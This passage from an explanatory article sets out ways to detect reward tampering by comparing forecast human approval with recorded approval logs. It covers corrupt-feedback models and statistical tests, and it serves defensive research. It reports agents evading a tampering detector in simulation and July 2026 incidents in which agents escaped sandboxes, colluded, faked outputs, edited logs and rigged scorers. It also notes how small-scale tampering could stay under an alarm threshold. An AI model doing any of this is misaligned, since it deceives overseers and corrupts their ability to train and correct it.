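# Detecting reward tampering by comparing predicted with recorded human approval

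## What is compared, and how a feedback channel can be corrupted

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system alters the feedback used to train or evaluate it, and so earns a high score without doing what people wanted. This is a concern because developers often train AI systems on records of human approval, and a capable system may be able to reach the computers that store them. One way to look for tampering is to have someone without access to the records predict how often people will approve of the system's outputs, then compare that prediction with the recorded approval. If recorded approval is much higher than predicted, something may have interfered with the records, or the prediction may have been wrong. Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete procedure, so any assessment of it has to rest on evidence about its parts.

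### From a person's judgment to a number in a log

In the simplest arrangement, a person reads an output of the AI system and presses a button to approve or reject it. Software logs the press as a 1 or a 0, and a training program adjusts the system so that outputs like those that received a 1 become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the logged approvals, and use it to score many more outputs than people could read. Because the reward model learns from the log, an error there can also distort the scores of outputs that no person ever saw.

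For example, a company might log 10,000 approve-or-reject judgments of an AI assistant's answers each week. The assistant answers a customer's question about a refund. A rater sees the question and answer on a screen, decides the answer is wrong, and presses reject. The rating page sends a message to a server, which writes a row containing the item ID, the rater ID, the time, and a 0 for reject. At the end of the week, a program collects the rows, removes duplicates and incomplete entries, and passes the rest to the training process.

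The feedback channel is everything between the rater's decision, called the true approval, and the number that the training process reads, called the recorded approval. Any difference between the two is corruption, whether it comes from a bug in the rating page, a badly written clean-up program or something else. Reward tampering is corruption caused by the AI system's own behaviour.

### The corrupt-feedback model

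Textbook reinforcement learning leaves no room for any of this, since it assumes that the reward the learner observes always matches the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, dropped that assumption. Their model, which they developed at the AI company DeepMind, runs in repeated steps. The learning system, or agent, takes an action in the world and also puts a query to a supervisor, for example a request to rate an action. The supervisor's reply is the true feedback, *d*. What the agent receives is

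observed feedback = *c*(*s′*, *k*, *d*)

where *k* is the query, *s′* is the state of the world after the agent has acted, and *c* is the corruption function. Tampering enters through *s′*. An action changes the world, including whatever part of the world carries the feedback, and the changed world then determines what happens to the reply on its way back. If *c* returns *d* untouched, the channel is sound. In an approve-or-reject log *d* is either 0 or 1, so the corruption function can do only two kinds of damage: turn a rejection into an approval, or the reverse.

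Learning is impossible if *c* can be any function. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same team, gives the simplest example, a corruption function that overwrites every reply with a constant. If the constant is 1, the log holds 10,000 ones whatever the raters thought. Less crude functions can do as much harm. Suppose that raters approve of polite answers and reject curt ones, and that the channel records their replies correctly. The log would be the same, row for row, if raters instead approved of the curt answers and rejected the polite ones, and the channel swapped every value. No analysis of the log alone can distinguish these two cases.

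Learning from such a log, or checking it, therefore requires an outside assumption. Uesato and colleagues assumed that corruption adds the same offset to all feedback in a given state, regardless of which action the query is about. Such an offset doesn't change the ranking of actions. They used this assumption to design decoupled approval, a training method in which the agent gets feedback on an action sampled independently of the one it takes. They acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate the assumption. Comparing the log with a forecast requires a different assumption, that someone can estimate true approval by a method the corruption doesn't affect.

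### Measuring corruption when the truth is visible

In a simulation, experimenters can see both the intended feedback and the feedback the agent receives. REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks stores the current reward. The agent can change the stored reward by pushing the blocks or carrying them off. The experimenters know the correct value because their software sets it.

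Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10.0 at any point. A small apple was worth 1 and a large apple 10. An agent that learned in the standard way from the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average true reward of 1.0. An agent that learned directly from the true rewards collected 14.8, and 6% of its episodes met the definition of tampering. The tampering rate for the standard agents varied by 20% across three training runs, but the difference between the two kinds of agent is far larger.

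The agent that crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes did not learn from the blocks, so it had nothing to gain from moving them. Kumar and colleagues point out that random exploration and the ordinary physics of the environment can both disturb the blocks. They say that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the mechanism in working order, and they advise comparing an agent's corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent. Even an observer with a perfect view of the truth therefore measures only corruption and has to argue separately for tampering, and an observer who has only a forecast has weaker evidence.

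The same experiments give a reason to check the recorded approval instead of watching the agent. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. It detected every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place, penalising the agent for suspected tampering and ending the episode when the suspicion was strong. The new agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without causing the episode to be ended early. Comparing recorded with expected approval checks the result of the agent's actions, so a new way of changing the recorded approval does not by itself defeat the comparison.

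### The gap, and what it is made of

Outside a simulation, nobody can observe true approval directly. Kumar and colleagues describe a trading firm whose AI system subtly alters the function that computes net profit. The firm could expose the fault by selling all its assets and counting the cash, but doing so regularly would cost too much, and the firm loses a great deal before anyone notices. Similarly, a company that collects ratings can check a few judgments with its raters, but hardly all 10,000 every week.

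A forecast stands in for the missing truth. Here it means a probability of approval, stated for each item by a model or a person with no access to the recorded value. The gap is the recorded approval minus the forecast. Adding and subtracting the true approval splits it in two:

gap = recorded − forecast

= (recorded − true) + (true − forecast)

= corruption + forecast error

The identity holds exactly for a single item or for an average over many, however the corruption came about. Its weakness is that an observer sees only the sum, not its separate terms.

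For a single item, the sum of corruption and forecast error is almost useless for detecting tampering. Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and the log holds a 1, which gives a gap of 0.2 whatever the rater decided. If the rater approved the answer, corruption is 0 and forecast error is 0.2. If the rater rejected it and something changed the logged value to 1, corruption is 1 and forecast error is −0.8.

Averages can be more informative, but the ambiguity remains. Suppose the forecasts for one week average 70% and the log holds 7,300 approvals out of 10,000, a gap of three percentage points, or 300 approvals. The cases in the first three rows below all produce this gap, and the last row shows corruption that produces no gap.

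| What happened | True | Forecast | Recorded | Corruption | Forecast error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 rejections became approvals; the forecast was right | 70% | 70% | 73% | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Sound channel; the forecast was too low | 73% | 70% | 73% | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 500 rejections became approvals; the forecast was too high | 68% | 70% | 73% | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| 300 rejections became approvals; the forecast was too high | 67% | 70% | 70% | +3 | −3 | 0 |

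To treat a gap between predicted and recorded approval as evidence of corruption, we need an estimate of the likely forecast error. Some of that error is chance, which is unavoidable when a probability is compared with a yes-or-no answer, and its average shrinks as the number of items grows. Systematic error is shared by many items, so averaging does not remove it. If raters have become slightly more lenient since the forecaster last saw data, a comparison over 10,000 items will measure the resulting gap very precisely, even though tampering did not cause it.

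Election observers face the same problem. The ballots as voters cast them are the hidden truth, the official result is the record, and an exit poll or a count from a sample of polling stations serves as the forecast. The difference between poll and result combines fraud or miscounting with polling error, and people were arguing over how much to attribute to each long before AI systems had approval logs.

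### Where corruption gets in

The most obvious form of corruption is a change to the stored value. For example, the rater pressed reject, but the row holds a 1 instead of a 0. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering with the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting each of its outputs, if the observed feedback is the same. Altering a setting in the program that converts button presses into numbers is therefore the same form of corruption. In all these cases the rater's decision and the stored value disagree, so comparing them would reveal the change.

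Corruption can also start earlier, with the rater. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. An assistant that draws the user into addictive games may make the user's preferences easier to satisfy and so raise its ratings. This fully counts as corruption in their model, because they define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. For the same reason, true approval has to include the judgment a person *would* have made without the interference. The boundary is hard to draw, since a clear explanation also changes a rater's mind and few people would call that manipulation. Kumar and colleagues say that tampering can be tricky to define precisely. An influenced rater will also confirm the recorded value if asked, so checks on the log miss this form of corruption.

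Finally, a log can mislead even when every stored value is accurate, if some judgments never reach it. Suppose raters make 11,000 judgments in a week and approve 70% of the answers, giving 7,700 approvals and 3,300 rejections. If 1,000 of the rejections never arrive, the log holds its usual 10,000 rows, and each row matches its rater's decision, but the recorded approval rate is 77%, seven points above the true rate. To measure this error, the forecaster needs forecasts for all 11,000 answers that raters saw. Using forecasts for only the logged answers would probably understate the error, because a good forecaster would have expected less approval for the missing ones.

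### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Outside simulations, AI systems have also interfered with the machinery that scores them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test computers and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company traced some of the behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more frequent, and training reinforced them.

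In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of joint efforts to fool or tamper with the evaluation's automated scorer, and its main purpose seemed to be learning how that scorer worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who took part in the investigation, adds that the agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, although the fakes the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also edited some activity logs they could access, but in material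 covering July 7 to 13, the investigators saw no successful edit of the source records behind the transcripts.

All this effort gained the agents nothing. They had read in a published description of the evaluation that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's internal version made no such check.

On July 19, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different unreleased model also broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster in its research environment. The same report describes another agent that had tried to rig its own test, starting on July 9. It replaced a trusted software image in a shared cache with one it controlled, so that the computer it was meant to break into would run its code. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran the substitute. The scorer in the Hugging Face episode was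 a program, not a human rater, so these accounts contain no case of an agent rewriting a log of human approval. They do show agents trying to find out how a scorer worked and gaining control of computers inside a developer's research environment. An agent with that kind of access to the server that holds an approval log could easily change a 0 to a 1.

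## Making a forecast of human approval that tampering cannot reach

### Which approval to forecast

An AI system that can change a 0 to a 1 in an approval log can also corrupt a forecast learned from that log. Suppose that approval would be 70% each week, but tampering raises the recorded figure to 73%. A model trained on the log will learn to predict 73%, so its predictions will nearly match the recorded approval and the tampering will go unnoticed. A forecaster who predicts what raters would decide if the feedback channel were intact should still arrive at 70%.

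Only a forecast of true approval can expose tampering. The log matches the raters' decisions until the recording channel fails, so examples from before the failure can't show whether a forecaster has learned to predict the log or the decisions.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked with this kind of forecast in the 2010s, though to choose an AI system's actions, not to check a log. His Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. In the simplest version, Arthur asks a question-answering system what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Altering a stored rating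 does not change the correct answer to that question.

Christiano was less comfortable with an agent that learns about approval only from examples. Such an agent eventually learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will later enter. Christiano argued that it would still not try to manipulate the entries, because it picks the action with the highest predicted approval and does not act to raise future ratings. Its predictions are unsuitable for detecting tampering, however, because if something else alters the entries, the agent will learn to predict the altered values.

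A second essay, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, turns the hypothetical rating into one that people can sometimes observe. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that has a small chance, say 0.001%, of landing heads. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a person. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it landed heads, and acts on that prediction. Because the system can't foresee the result of the flip, it has to make every prediction as if someone might check it.

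At 10,000 judgments a week, a 0.001% chance of consulting the person would mean about one consultation every ten weeks. Christiano expected weak predictors to need far more, and a 3% chance would give 300 a week. He considered the communication channel an existing point of failure and the predictor a new one. Consulting the person at random makes the forecasts testable, but it does not protect the person's answer on its way back.

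A more recent essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects the algorithms that Christiano proposed for building such agents but defends the underlying idea. An agent that seeks a high evaluation from a human in the future can gain by brainwashing that human. If the agent judges its plans by the human's present standards, brainwashing scores badly. For an approval log, this suggests forecasting how raters would judge by the standards they held before the assistant could influence them. Such a forecast might reveal manipulation that the raters themselves would not report. The essay leaves open what happens when the learned model of a person diverges from the real person. In a comparison with a log, that divergence would appear as forecast error.

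### Training data from outside the suspected channel

A forecaster of true approval needs examples that the system being judged could not have altered, such as judgments made before the period of suspected tampering. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) split data by time, using votes from Arena, a platform where people compare the outputs of two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. They trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes and tested it on 6,858 later ones. They chose this split to imitate ordinary data collection rather than to guard against tampering, but a tampering check could divide its data the same way.

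The drawback is that old data becomes outdated. Chi and colleagues note that their test included newer and more advanced outputs than any in the training data. A company's assistant and its raters' expectations will also change. Old judgments are also safe only if they predate the tampering, and perhaps nobody knows when it began.

Alternatively, the company could use a protected channel. Each week, after the assistant has answered, it could draw 300 of the 10,000 items at random and have raters enter their decisions on a separate system that the assistant can't reach. The draw has to be unpredictable, or the assistant could behave differently on the items that people will check. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that his analysis of the counterfactual loop applies more or less directly to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from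 labelled examples (here, the labels would be the protected judgments).

On their own, 300 judgments can estimate an approval rate of 70% only to within about five percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect a three-point gap. They are more useful for adjusting an existing model. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and also compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. The models' overall verdicts matched the datasets' reference labels 66.5% of the time on average. The researchers then left the models unchanged and used some of the reference labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute. Agreement on the remaining pairs rose to 72.0%.

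In a further test on three of the datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A few hundred protected judgments may therefore be enough to fit a forecaster to a particular group of raters, although some of the reference labels came from AI systems or benchmark rules rather than people.

### Fixing the forecast before the judgments arrive

The forecaster should see each answer but not its rating. After the assistant answers, the forecaster states a probability of approval for each answer, and someone stores the forecasts where the assistant can't reach them. The raters see the answers only after that. If the forecaster works after the ratings are recorded, knowing the ratings may influence the forecasts, and whoever runs the comparison may drop forecasts that fit the ratings badly.

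Storage needs as much care as timing. An agent with administrator access, like those in the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI, could edit a forecast file as easily as a log if both were stored on the same machines. To expose such edits, the company could compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes with any edit, and give it to another organisation to keep. The forecasts should also be kept secret, which a hash does not ensure. A system that knew them could limit its tampering so that the gap between predicted and recorded approval was too small to attract attention.

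The company should also fix the forecasting procedure, including the model version, prompt, output format and method of averaging, before the first judgment comes in. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked a language model which of two answers was better, on a five-point scale, then repeated the test with a different output format but the same prompt, random seed and other settings. The model's two judgments agreed on only 47.2% of 500 items. The new format moved its preference from answer A to answer B on 146 items and from B to A on three. Anyone free to choose the format after seeing the log could create a gap between predicted and recorded approval or make one disappear.

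### How independent is another language model?

Another language model is the obvious choice for a cheap forecaster, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

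The pattern went beyond relatives. To compare two models, Goel and colleagues computed

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The more similar a model was to the one marking it, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship weakened but persisted when the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. The task was marking answers as correct, not predicting approval, but the implication for a gap test is uncomfortable. A forecaster that resembles the judged system will probably expect too much approval for its answers. The inflated forecast shrinks the gap and can hide real tampering.

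Choosing a model from a different company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Goel and colleagues similarly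 found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings for 450 of the pairs with ratings they had assigned by hand. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This task is closer to forecasting approval, but the correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. If a human rating is eccentric, every model that misses it will appear to make the same error.

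Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reduced that problem by using data with 100 human judgments per item. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an error whenever a model departed from the human majority, then estimated how many independent models would carry the same information as the panel:

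effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine if their errors are independent (*r* = 0) and as one if they always err together (*r* = 1). Kohli measured *r* at 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would have all been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

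The most recent measurements are in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested several groups of models, including current ones, on the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a preference benchmark for models that judge AI outputs.

| Group of models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
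| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three competing companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation between errors was 0.07 for a frontier model and an open-weight one. A company checking a frontier assistant must therefore choose between a more accurate forecaster and a more independent one. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the accuracy gap narrowed to six points, with 71% for GPT, Claude and Grok and 65% for the open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, and the protected judgments could serve as that set.

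Models can also agree with each other and disagree with the human record. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model whose training data included 160,800 human choices between two responses. After training, in 26% of the pairs, the reward model still preferred the response that people had rejected. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo, a separately trained model, label the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training on these choices, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with it both times.

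As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with these choices. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to noise in the human data. Even switching to another type of model may not remove the shared errors, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judging model. If three language models all forecast less approval than the log contains, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

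### How accurately anyone can predict a verdict

People do not agree with each other perfectly, which limits how accurately any forecaster can predict their approval. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary users' votes on AI answers with the judgments of experts, graduate students who checked the facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The experts agreed with the users between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, depending on the expert and the AI models being compared. They agreed with each other 89.8% of the time in one set of comparisons and 79.4% in the other. GPT-4 agreed with the users 75.6% of the time.

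Newer models have not made individual votes easy to predict. In October 2026, Chi and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time when it predicted from the code alone which of two websites Arena users preferred, and 69.1% when it also had a record of an AI agent trying out the sites. The reward model they had trained on older votes reached 68.2% and 70.2%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model predicted the human winner in 88% of mathematics comparisons but in only 72% to 74% of those in other categories.

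Much of the remaining error reflects disagreement among people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. A language model making yes-or-no judgments was right 93% of the time where all five agreed (about a quarter of the items), 80% where a majority did, and 75.5% where the leading label had only a plurality.

This limit may tighten as AI outputs improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) describes listeners choosing between two synthetic voices. An individual listener agreed with a clear majority 88.7% of the time on recordings with many audible flaws, but only 76.4% of the time on clips from four commercial systems. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each commercial pair into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed 53% of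 the time, barely better than chance.

### Calibration and averages

Accuracy on single items is a poor guide to whether a forecast is suitable for detecting tampering. If raters approve of 70% of the answers in a log, a forecaster that always predicts approval is right 70% of the time without examining any of them. A gap test needs calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if raters approve of 80% of the items to which it gives an 80% chance of approval, and likewise for every other probability.

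Researchers often measure departures from this ideal with expected calibration error. They group forecasts of similar probability and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of positive outcomes. For example, if a forecaster gives 2,000 answers an 80% chance of approval and raters approve 1,500 of them, the error for that group is five percentage points. The overall figure is the average of the groups' absolute errors, weighted by group size.

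Language models are often badly calibrated at first, but training can help. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for a standard model and 5.2% for the best specially trained one. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that picks the better of two responses. After the researchers used half of a test set to rescale the model's confidence, its calibration error on the other half was below 3%.

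Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used a scoring rule to reward models for stating probabilities close to the outcomes. Such a rule also affects what a forecaster has reason to report. Training reduced the calibration error of two small models, from 18.5% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 11.8% to 8.8% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, rescaling the untrained model's probabilities did slightly better, reducing the error to 8.3%. The models were predicting votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, so these results are weak evidence about real raters.

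A forecaster can also track human opinion closely and still be miscalibrated. In *EuroExec* (2026), the model DeepSeek v4-Pro gave scores that correlated strongly with human scores, but it overrated the best AI models and underrated the worst. A forecaster with that bias would predict too much approval for a strong assistant, hiding any tampering, and too little for a weak one, making it look suspicious. Even a calibration error of 3%, if all the errors ran in the same direction, would put the forecast for 10,000 judgments off by 300 approvals, the same size as the tampering in the example.

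The task is feasible because averages are much easier to forecast than single verdicts. Suppose each of 10,000 answers has a 70% chance of approval, and nobody can predict the individual verdicts any better than that. The best guess for every answer is approval, and that guess will be wrong about 3,000 times. But if the judgments are independent, the total number of approvals has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 46, so it will usually fall within 90 of 7,000.

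Real disagreements also largely cancel out. Jha compared domain experts with crowd workers on 2,885 pairs of answers where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. But switching from one group to the other typically changed an AI model's overall win rate by only about 1.9 percentage points.

That remainder is still systematic error. In a log of 10,000 judgments, 1.9 points would be 190 approvals, about four times the standard deviation expected from chance. The error can be larger. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of comparisons according to users, but in 89.4% according to one of the experts. A forecast therefore has to specify whose approval it predicts. Language models may match one group's judgments better than another's, since all three that Jha tested agreed more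 often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

A company can use the protected judgments to estimate such an offset and subtract it, but this saves only a limited amount of human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, when the judging model is no more capable than the model under evaluation, no correction method can cut the trusted data required by more than half. For a company checking its most capable assistant, a forecaster could at best halve the number of protected human judgments needed.

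## Testing whether the gap is larger than forecast error

A statistical test of the gap starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the channel is sound and forecast error explains the whole gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if that assumption is true. A small p-value is evidence that forecast error doesn't explain the whole gap, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of forecast error used to calculate it.

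### The average gap and its standard error

Single verdicts are too hard to predict for an item-by-item test, so the simplest useful test averages the gap over a whole week. If *pᵢ* is the forecast probability for item *i*, *yᵢ* is the logged value (0 or 1) and *n* is the number of items, then

average gap = Σ(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*) / *n*

standard error = √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*

*z* = average gap / standard error

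The term *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *pᵢ*. It peaks at 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and falls towards zero as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if every forecast probability were exactly right and the judgments were independent.

Suppose one week's forecasts average 62%, the log holds 6,400 approvals out of 10,000 items (64%), and the variance averages 0.20 per item. The variance would be 0.24 if every forecast were 62%, but forecasts closer to 0 or 1 lower it. The standard error is √(0.20 / 10,000), or 0.45 percentage points, so the two-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that far above zero about four times in a million.

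Health services use nearly the same calculation to find hospitals with unusually high death rates. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) describe how a risk model gives each patient a probability of dying. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of deaths, which analysts compare with the actual number. Hospitals differ in ways that the model misses, so their results vary more than chance alone would produce. When Pavlou and colleagues applied the test to heart procedures in England and Wales without correcting for this extra variation, it flagged several more hospitals than the corrected versions did.

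### Adding systematic error

The calculation so far leaves out systematic error, such as the effect of a week in which raters are unusually lenient. The remedy is to add the variance of the systematic error to the sampling variance:

*z* = (average gap − *μ*) / √(*s*² + *σ*²)

Here *s* is the standard error from the previous calculation, *μ* is the average systematic error, and *σ* is its standard deviation from week to week. If *μ* is zero and *σ* is 1.5 points, the total standard error is √(0.45² + 1.5²), or 1.57 points. The same two-point gap is then only 1.3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur in about one clean week in ten.

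An alarm set at three standard errors would now require a gap of 4.7 points. With approval at 62%, raters reject 3,800 of 10,000 answers. If tampering turned one in eight of those rejections into approvals, it would add 475 approvals, or 4.75 points, and would set off the alarm only about half the time. Smaller-scale tampering would usually go unnoticed, and logging more items would barely help.

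| Items logged in the week | Sampling error | Gap needed for an alarm, no systematic error | Gap needed, systematic error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 points | 4.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.45 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | 0.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 0.1 points | 4.5 points |

The test therefore depends more on *σ* than on anything else. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, advise against asking experts to guess it, because in their experience people severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. They instead estimate it from negative controls, cases where the true effect should be zero. For a study of the 2009 swine flu vaccine, they chose 93 conditions that the vaccine should not cause,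 such as a bruised toe. If the estimated effects for these conditions vary more than chance would explain, the excess is systematic error.

This correction can have a large effect. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* reports that 10 of 22 negative controls were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.00625, though chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. After the researchers calibrated the test against the controls, none were significant.

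For an approval log, the negative controls would be weeks in which the company knows the channel was sound, and there may not be many of them. With twenty such weeks, the estimate of the total standard error would be uncertain by about 16%, so the correct alarm threshold could easily be anywhere between 4 and 5.5 points. The method also assumes that the systematic error in a new week resembles the errors in these weeks. Schuemie and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in their work "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no systematic error.

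Quality-control engineers can use a shortcut to estimate the extra variation from the monitored series itself. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains that ordinary control limits, set three standard errors either side of the average, become too narrow when samples are very large. Laney's correction multiplies their width by the average absolute change in *z* from one period to the next, divided by 1.128. For the weekly gaps in the example, this factor would be about 3.5, which gives the same threshold of 4.7 points. The method doesn't require a set of clean weeks, but this means that any tampered weeks are included in the estimate. Intermittent tampering would widen the limits, and tampering that had been constant from the start would be part of the average.

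### The likelihood of the whole log

An average discards information about which answers received the unexpected approvals. A likelihood test uses every row. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes one for finding malicious voters on Chatbot Arena. Applied to an approval log, it would work as follows:

1. For each item, take the forecast probability of what the log contains: *pᵢ* for an approval, 1 − *pᵢ* for a rejection.
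2. Multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood *L* of the whole log, and compute *T* = −2 ln *L*. The less probable the log, the larger *T*.
3. Simulate many logs by drawing each item at random with its forecast probability, and compute *T* for each.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated logs whose *T* is at least as large as that of the real one.

This version of the test is poor at detecting inflated approval. Suppose a log has 10,000 items, each with a forecast of 62%. Approval is the likelier outcome for every item, so the most probable log is all approvals, and a log with 6,400 approvals is more probable than a typical one with 6,200. Nearly all the simulated logs will have a larger *T* than the log with 6,400, and its p-value will be close to 1. When forecasts vary, changing a rejection to an approval makes the log more probable if that item's forecast was 90% and less probable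 if it was 10%.

Particle physicists have made a similar mistake by using the likelihood of a data set to judge how well it fits a model. Heinrich's *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood* gives an example in which data from a triangular distribution are more likely to pass a test for an exponential distribution than exponential data are.

A better test compares how probable the log is with and without tampering. The leaderboard proposal does this when the defender can also estimate how an attacker would vote. In an approval log, if tampering turns a fraction *f* of rejections into approvals, an item with forecast *p* has a recorded approval probability of *q* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). The likelihood ratio is the product of *q*/*p* for every logged approval and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) for every logged rejection, so extra approvals always count as evidence of tampering. The p-value again comes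 from simulated logs. Each simulation should also shift all the forecasts by a randomly drawn systematic error, as Schuemie and colleagues do with their expected counts of illness. Otherwise the simulated logs will vary too little, and the p-value will be too small.

Another common approach, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, groups the forecasts by size and compares expected with recorded approvals in each group. It can detect errors that cancel out in the overall average, but its result can depend heavily on the choice of groups. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. By changing only the grouping, they obtained p-values from 0 to 0.91 for a single set of predictions. A company would have to fix the groups and the rest of the procedure before seeing the log.

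### Ranking a new gap among clean ones

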